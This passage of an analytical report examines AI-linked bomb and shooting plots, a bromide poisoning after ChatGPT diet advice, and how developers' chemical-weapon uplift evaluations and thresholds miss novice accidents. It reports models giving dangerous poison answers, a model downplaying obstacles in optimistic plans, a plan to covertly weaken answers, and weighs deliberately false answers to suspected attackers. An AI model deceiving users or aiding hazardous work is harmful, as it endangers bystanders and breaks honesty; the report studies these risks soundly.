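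No court has established that AI contributed to either explosion, so the case is evidence only about responders. The material seized in Srinagar killed more people than most completed attacks do. Like the injuries to officers in the drug laboratory records, these deaths show that harm to outsiders can continue after an arrest, because the police have to move, store and test whatever they seize.

#### A conversation that led to an arrest

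In October 2026, police in Sydney charged a 29-year-old man who allegedly used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to discuss shooting people at a childcare centre near his home. Police said Interpol had flagged the conversations (Singh, 2026, *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans*). Prosecutors warned of a "catastrophic" risk if he were released, and the court kept him in custody.

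The allegation concerns guns, but it suggests that talking to a chatbot can expose a plotter, much as contact with a wanted adviser may have exposed the Khayat brothers. But if a person runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no company can see the conversation.

| Case | Reported use of AI | Attackers or suspects hurt | Outsiders hurt | Status of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, motorcycle training | Advice on a manoeuvre | 18 dead | None reported in training | Former fighters' recollections |
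| Las Vegas, 2025 (explosives) | Questions while planning | Driver, who shot himself | Seven, with minor injuries | Police account; attacker dead |
| Palm Springs, 2025 (explosives) | Questions about explosives | Bomber killed | Four injured | Investigators' account; attacker dead |
| Essex (explosives) | Encouragement | Nobody | Nobody; 80 properties evacuated | On trial |
| Sydney, 2026 (guns) | Conversation about an attack | Nobody | Nobody | Charged |

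The table includes no convictions. The evidence that a suspect hurt someone is strongest in the two completed attacks, but the main suspect in each is dead, so there will be no trial at which a defence lawyer could challenge what the police said about AI. The living suspects can dispute the claims against them, but their cases had not reached a verdict when these reports appeared.

The cases also can't show which kind of harm is typical. Only the Nigerian story involves a clear accident, and it comes from an insurgent army. None of the five involves a toxic chemical.

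### Poisons

There is better evidence that people have asked chatbots about poisons than that they have used the answers in attacks. In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported on ChatGPT answers that experts called "deadly accurate", which suggests that a chatbot's errors won't reliably protect the public. Any attacks that followed could be hard to find, though. If 300 people asked and one in 100 of them had a victim in mind, there would be three such people worldwide, too few to notice in any country's poisoning statistics.

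Who gets hurt also depends on what an accurate answer leaves out. An answer may be correct about what a poison does to a victim but omit the danger to the person handling it. GPT-4o, for example, often left out safe distances when researchers tested it on chemical emergencies. An expert grading such an answer for its usefulness to a poisoner would call it accurate, but a novice who relied on it might be the first person hurt. It could be fair to grade the answer as both dangerous and unreliable.

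#### A poisoning with no attacker

The clearest medical account of chemical harm after AI advice is *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025). It describes a 60-year-old man, with no wish to hurt anyone, who consulted ChatGPT about his diet and then took a bromide compound for three months. Bromism, or bromide poisoning, was common a century ago, when many sedatives contained bromide, but is now rare.

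He went to hospital because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He became increasingly paranoid, hallucinated and tried to leave, and the hospital held him for psychiatric treatment. He stayed for three weeks. At first he did not tell the doctors what he had been taking, and they learned about the diet only after treatment had improved his condition.

The doctors were much more certain that bromide had poisoned the man than they were about the AI's role. They never saw his conversations, so they could not tell whether he had received bad advice, misunderstood reasonable advice or ignored a warning. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT a question of their own, the answer lacked a specific health warning. That makes his account more plausible, but his question may have been different, and a model can answer the same question differently on another day.

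He had studied nutrition at college and regarded the diet as an experiment on himself. A user like this might feel able to judge an answer without knowing enough to do so. Like the novices in the trials who were certain but wrong, he had no obvious reason to stop until he felt ill, and by then the poison was affecting his judgement.

The formula counts only people who look into an attack, so it leaves out people like him, who could easily outnumber the attackers. In an example with invented numbers, a million people ask a chatbot about chemicals in their homes or diets, and bad advice poisons one in 10,000 of them, or 100 people. In the same example, 50 would-be attackers do hazardous work with a 30% chance of an accident each, so about 15 of them have one. An estimate of who suffers from a model's chemical errors would be badly wrong if it covered only people with bad intentions.

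The same safety policy can also affect the two groups differently. Better warnings would protect the man on a strange diet without putting anyone else at risk, but they might let a would-be poisoner work for longer without hurting himself, which in some versions of the model increases the harm to outsiders.

### Why failures are easier to find

Most recorded AI cases are known because somebody found the conversations. When a company or a police force notices a suspect's chats and an arrest follows, as in the alleged Sydney plot, the same discovery puts the case on record and stops the plot. A plot that nobody noticed could not have entered the record this way, whether it succeeded, injured the plotter or came to nothing.

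Detected plots look less competent than undetected ones would, because someone who describes his intentions at length to a commercial chatbot is probably less careful than average, and carelessness may also make him worse at the work. A list of such people would therefore understate what AI can do for a patient attacker.

Bombings are an exception to this pattern, because an explosion is hard to miss and the police will search the attacker's devices afterwards. That is how the public learned that the Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombers had used AI. A successful poisoning may look like an illness, and if a doctor records the death as natural, nobody opens a murder inquiry or reads the poisoner's chats. Failures could therefore be even more overrepresented among chemical cases than among bombings.

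Accidents at home are probably even harder to find, just as they were among the older plots. If an injury looks like an ordinary mishap, the police have no reason to read the injured person's AI chats.

The Nigerian deaths show how long such accidents can stay hidden. The training accident killed 18 fighters, more people than the bombs in Las Vegas and Palm Springs combined. If the identification of the Kukawa assault is right, the fighters died before late November 2024, but the public first heard about them in July 2026, when Juelich, a researcher who had travelled to northeast Nigeria, published her interviews. The AI Incident Database added the episode that August.

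Cases are hard to document partly because nobody sees all the evidence. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that AI companies may detect suspicious behaviour and intelligence agencies may hold classified reports, while researchers learn other things from interviews. Hospitals also hold evidence, but a doctor treating a man for exposure to unexplained fumes has no access to the patient's chatbot conversations, and the company that stores them does not know he is in hospital.

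## What uplift evaluations measure and miss

AI companies usually test whether a model could help someone make a weapon before they release it, and they publish the results in a document called a system card. They compare the results with thresholds set in advance. These thresholds mostly concern functional weapons, so a model can stay below the threshold and still lead more people into hazardous work.

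### Where developers draw the line

Amazon's threshold depends on reliability. According to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), a model crosses it by giving expert-level, interactive instruction that "enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon" and that goes materially beyond what public tools and research offer.

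The word "reliably" can exclude AI help that greatly increases the number of completed attacks. If one novice in 1,000 completes an attack without AI and ten in 1,000 do so with it, completed attacks increase tenfold. But 99% of the novices still fail, so hardly anyone would call the help reliable.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, a model crosses the company's first threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons. The threshold does not require reliability, so a tenfold increase might well count. But the weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", which excludes both a plot against one household and a garage accident. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate science degree, which is more training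 than most novices have. A second threshold covers new kinds of weapons and depends on whether a model could replace one of a few world-leading specialists.

Other developers use ratings. OpenAI gave both of its GPT-6.2 models a "High" rating for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Reflection AI gave Beam, an open-weight model it released in November 2026, a "Limited" rating for chemical risk. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) defines this as not materially expanding the threat compared with similar open-weight models. A relative standard like this can miss gradual change. If each new model were 5% more helpful to an attacker than the last, no single release would look important, but after ten releases the newest model would be 63% more helpful than the original.

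### What companies test in chemistry

Companies group chemical and biological weapons together, but most of their published tests concern biology. Anthropic's five automated evaluations of Mythos 5.1 for these weapons were all biological. For chemistry it relied on red teaming, in which specialists try to develop an attack scenario with the model and then rate its help from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts rated the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert. A third gave it 0, meaning no useful help beyond textbooks or a simple web search. They may have asked about different things, or some may have been better at getting answers out of the model, but there were too few raters to tell.

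For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic did no dedicated chemical red teaming and relied on monitoring and on classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous content. It limited its testing because it judged Opus 5 no more capable in this area than a model it had already tested. That reasoning suits measuring the most help a model can give, but it is less suited to assessing the risk of accidents, because a weaker model may make more mistakes.

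OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a chapter on "Biological and Chemical Capabilities", but the headings for the evaluations behind its two highest ratings name only biology. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical". None has chemistry in its name, though some may include chemical questions. The addendum lists medicinal chemistry among its tests of beneficial abilities. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside evaluation, has a similar emphasis and covers biological misuse.

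#### Multiple-choice questions

When companies do publish a chemistry score, it often comes from WMDP-Chem, a set of 408 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to chemical weapons. Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite got 71% right and Beam got 62.4%. The open-weight models that Reflection AI compared ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%.

Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. If Beam guessed at random on the questions it couldn't answer, a score of 62.4% would mean it could answer about half the questions.

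Reflection AI compared the probabilities each model assigned to the letters A to D and took the most probable letter as its answer, without having the model write one. This is a reasonable way to measure knowledge, but it doesn't show whether a model would explain a hazard clearly, leave out a warning or reassure someone who should stop. A novice also has to think of the question himself and has no list of four answers to choose from.

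Reflection AI acknowledges most of this, saying that higher accuracy "does not, by itself, demonstrate operational chemical-weapons capability". By the same reasoning, a low score does not show that a model is safe for the people around a novice. WMDP-Chem is the only test of chemical knowledge in the Beam report, although Reflection AI also based its rating on an outside evaluation and the practical barriers to misuse.

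Amazon's evidence is broader. It tested Nova 2.0 Lite on images of 105 chemicals. The model had to recognise each chemical and assess its danger before deciding whether to answer. This comes closer to measuring safety knowledge, but an overall accuracy score does not separate errors about hazards from other errors. Amazon also commissioned a study with nearly 800 participants, apparently the one in which Gupta and colleagues graded written plans. It placed the model below the threshold for chemical weapons.

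#### Why novices may get less attention

Anthropic says it's hard to be sure whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the first threshold, but it applies the safeguards as if it does. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the company's assessment therefore focuses on whether models can replace or speed up experts. If a company has already decided to protect against novices, another test of whether novices can succeed would change little, but the company still needs to know how they fail to understand who gets hurt.

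### What a completion score hides

Suppose a company tests two models with 100 novices each, and two people in each group finish the task, so both models have a completion score of 2%. Ten people using the first model reach the stage that would be hazardous in a real attempt, compared with 60 using the second. If one in five people who reached that stage in a real attempt had an accident, there would be two accidents with the first model and 12 with the second.

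Completion can be hard to define. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a three-day task with harmless bacteria. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet. Within two attempts, four people in the AI group and three in the other group got through all three days, but for one person in each group, the final laboratory analysis did not find the intended product.

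Those two people had passed every daily check. Someone working at home would probably have no such analysis and might go on to the next step mistaken about what he had made. The groups were far too small to show whether AI makes this mistake more or less likely.

A pass-or-fail result also omits confusion along the way. When Romero-Severson and colleagues tried an earlier version of ChatGPT that could use video and speech, it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The problem seemed to disappear with o1. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, argues that confident errors like this waste hours and make unsafe improvisation more likely. The effect on improvisation is plausible, but the pilot did not measure it.

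#### Experts correct errors that novices would follow

Anthropic observed that users who know how to challenge Mythos 5.1 catch more of its errors, while other users carry those errors into their later work. The model also tended to offer optimistic plans and play down practical obstacles until someone objected. Its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, still makes similar mistakes, at least in biology. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that the newer model has "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

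Evaluations that rely on experts can overestimate a novice's chance of success and underestimate his chance of an accident. An expert who notices a mistake asks again, gets a better answer and rates the corrected plan. That rating may fairly measure how much the model helps experts, but a novice would often work from the uncorrected plan.

Novices in the Scale AI study were often wrong when they felt certain. Someone who knows he has failed gets the same completion score as someone who wrongly thinks he has succeeded, but the second is more likely to continue.

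### Recording errors and near misses

Hong and colleagues argue that measuring progress step by step reveals effects that pass-or-fail scores miss, and they offer their trial as a template. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose also recording the number and type of mistakes in each part of a task.

They recommend splitting the task so that people can attempt each part even if they failed the one before. Otherwise, someone who gets stuck on the first day provides no data on the third day's work. But if everyone reaches the later parts, the results no longer show how many people would have got there without being moved ahead. To measure that, a trial would also need some participants who must complete each part before starting the next.

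Giving credit for partial progress does not help an evaluation if the first step is too hard. Reflection AI gave 20 people without a science background five hours to plan a biological task (included here only for comparison) using either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Plans could earn partial credit, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. Nobody worked without AI, so the trial could not measure uplift in the usual sense, but the low scores suggest that neither model helped most of these people much.

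Mistakes matter most for safety when they would have hurt someone in a real attempt. Observers could count these mistakes in a harmless, supervised task, much as airlines study near-collisions without waiting for a crash.

| What observers could record | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| The furthest stage each person reaches | How many people would get as far as hazardous work (*h*) |
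| Safety steps that people miss, and whether they notice | The chance of an accident (*a*) |
| How sure people are before each step | Whether they would carry on when they should stop |
| Whether a mistake would have endangered other people nearby | How many outsiders an accident would hurt (*b*) |
| Whether the AI introduced, missed or corrected the mistake | How much of the risk comes from the model |

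Researchers would need to report mistakes both per person and per step. If AI users get further, they have more chances to go wrong, so they might make more mistakes in total even if each step is safer.

#### Limits of harmless tasks

Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first among their requirements. No likely mistake should create a hazard, and someone should watch the participants at all times. These rules are right, but they make the test less realistic. Participants may be careless because they know nothing can hurt them, or extra careful because they know someone is watching, and it is unclear which effect is larger. Observers may also change the result by helping, as the Los Alamos staff did when volunteers got stuck.

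No one knows how many near misses correspond to one injury, so a near-miss count would be more useful for comparing groups than for predicting casualties. If people with AI missed twice as many safety steps as people with only the internet, that would be a warning even if the injury rate were unknown.

Serious mistakes may also be rare. If one participant in 100 makes a particular mistake, a trial with 100 people has about a 63% chance of including anyone who makes it, and it would take about 300 people to raise that chance to 95%. Comparing how often the mistake happens in two groups would take many more. Romero-Severson and colleagues think studies like theirs should aim for detailed description rather than statistical significance. That would help researchers find out how errors happen, but not whether AI makes them more common.

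Publishing the details of errors could also help attackers avoid them. For a similar reason, Reflection AI left several key items out of its scoring scheme. Researchers could publish how often errors occurred and keep the descriptions private.

Large trials are slow, so Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest running a few and using the results to build simulated tests for later models. OpenAI already uses one laboratory simulation. According to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), it measures how much of a biological workflow with harmless organisms the model can carry out on its own. No human takes part in the simulation, so it can't show what a novice would do with a wrong answer.

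### Do rare, very large attacks matter more?

Anthropic says it focuses mainly on chemical and biological risks with catastrophic consequences. A defender of completion scores could call this the right priority, because a single attack that hurts thousands of people would outweigh hundreds of garage accidents. On this view, a company with limited time should measure whether its model helps someone finish such an attack.

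The worked example shows roughly when this is correct. With error-prone help, accidents hurt 15 outsiders and 0.7 attacks are completed. Attacks hurt more outsiders than accidents do if the average completed attack hurts more than about 21 people. If it hurts about 190, attacks account for 90% of the harm to outsiders, and a completion score captures nearly everything that matters for them.

Attacks in the CBRN database hurt about 22 people on average, almost exactly the number at which the two kinds of harm are equal. The true average could be much higher if the record is missing the largest attacks. If 99 attacks in 100 hurt 20 people each, the remaining one would have to hurt about 17,000 to bring the average to 190. That is roughly three times the number usually given for people hurt in Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway.

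The defence is therefore good when the help gives someone a realistic chance of an extremely large attack. It is stronger for biology, because an infection can spread from person to person, and weaker for an amateur who gets partial help with a toxic chemical. Counting only accidents would also be a mistake, because accidents can protect outsiders when *c v* is greater than *b*.

Even a company that cares only about catastrophes has a reason to record partial progress, because it could use a rise in progress to anticipate completed attacks before completion scores rose. In the Active Site trial, too few people finished the core tasks to show whether AI helped, but their results on the intermediate steps gave a clearer signal.

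### Should a model give safety advice?

Better safety advice would help harmless users like the man with bromide poisoning, but it might also let an attacker continue for longer. Nobody seems to have tested how it affects people who mean harm.

Suppose that 100 people are doing hazardous work with error-prone help, and safety advice cuts their chance of an accident from 0.3 to 0.2. If an attack hurts ten people on average, the number of outsiders hurt falls from 22 to 18. If an attack hurts 100, the number rises from 85 to 90, because more of the attackers stay uninjured and finish. But good advice may also protect the neighbours when an accident happens. If it cuts the number of outsiders hurt per accident from 0.5 to 0.3, the total for attacks that hurt 100 is 86, almost the same as with no advice.

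These figures include only attackers, who are a tiny minority of the people who ask about chemical hazards. Suppose that 100,000 people ask for safety information, one of them is an attacker, and good answers save one in 1,000 of the others from an injury. The advice would prevent about 100 injuries. It would have to raise the attacker's chance of hurting 10,000 people by one percentage point to cancel that benefit. General safety information therefore seems worth giving unless the question reveals a dangerous plan.

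When a question does reveal one, a model can refuse to help with the work and still tell the attacker to stop, get away and call the emergency services. Unlike advice on how to carry on with less risk, this warning doesn't help him finish, and it may save the family upstairs. If he has already had an accident, telling him to be honest with the ambulance crew about what happened would also protect the responders.

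Common tests do not necessarily penalise partial help. In a biological refusal test that Reflection AI used, for example, an answer counts as a refusal if it declines the request or offers only general background or safer alternatives.

### Refusals and deliberately wrong answers

A model could also mislead a suspected attacker instead of refusing. This is appealing because he would know to look elsewhere after a refusal, while a plausible but false answer might waste weeks of his time. If the answer made him give up before he handled anything dangerous, nobody would be hurt.

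But the company cannot control where he fails. In the model of who gets hurt, a false answer that stops him early lowers *h*, while one that misleads him during hazardous work raises *a*. That error could injure the people next door, and the company would have caused it on purpose. Checking a false answer in advance would not solve this, because a novice may misread it or combine it with advice from elsewhere.

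Wrongly suspected users are an even bigger problem. Suppose that ten of a million chemistry questions come from attackers, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless questions. It would flag nine questions from attackers and about 10,000 from other people. If the model refused to answer, most of those other people would only lose some time. If it gave false answers and one in 1,000 of them got hurt as a result, about ten innocent people would be injured to mislead nine attackers.

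Real safeguards make such mistakes. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says that Fable 5's safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests, though they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. In Reflection AI's own safety test, Beam answered 81.5% of the harmless requests and refused or redirected the rest. Those users could at least see that they hadn't got what they asked for.

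Hidden interference has a partial precedent, though it concerned AI development rather than chemistry. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card for the same models, reports that Anthropic planned to weaken some answers without telling the user, in a narrow set of cases. After strong protests, Anthropic changed the policy within 48 hours so that users could see when a weaker model had taken over. Weakening answers is not the same as giving false instructions, but the protests suggest that users object quickly when they can't tell whether a model is trying to help them. With chemical hazards, such doubts could be dangerous because someone might ignore a correct warning.

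Refusal also puts bystanders at risk. A determined person may turn to an unprotected open-weight model that makes more mistakes, which would make him less likely to finish but more likely to have an accident. Switching him to a weaker model carries the same risk unless that model also refuses.
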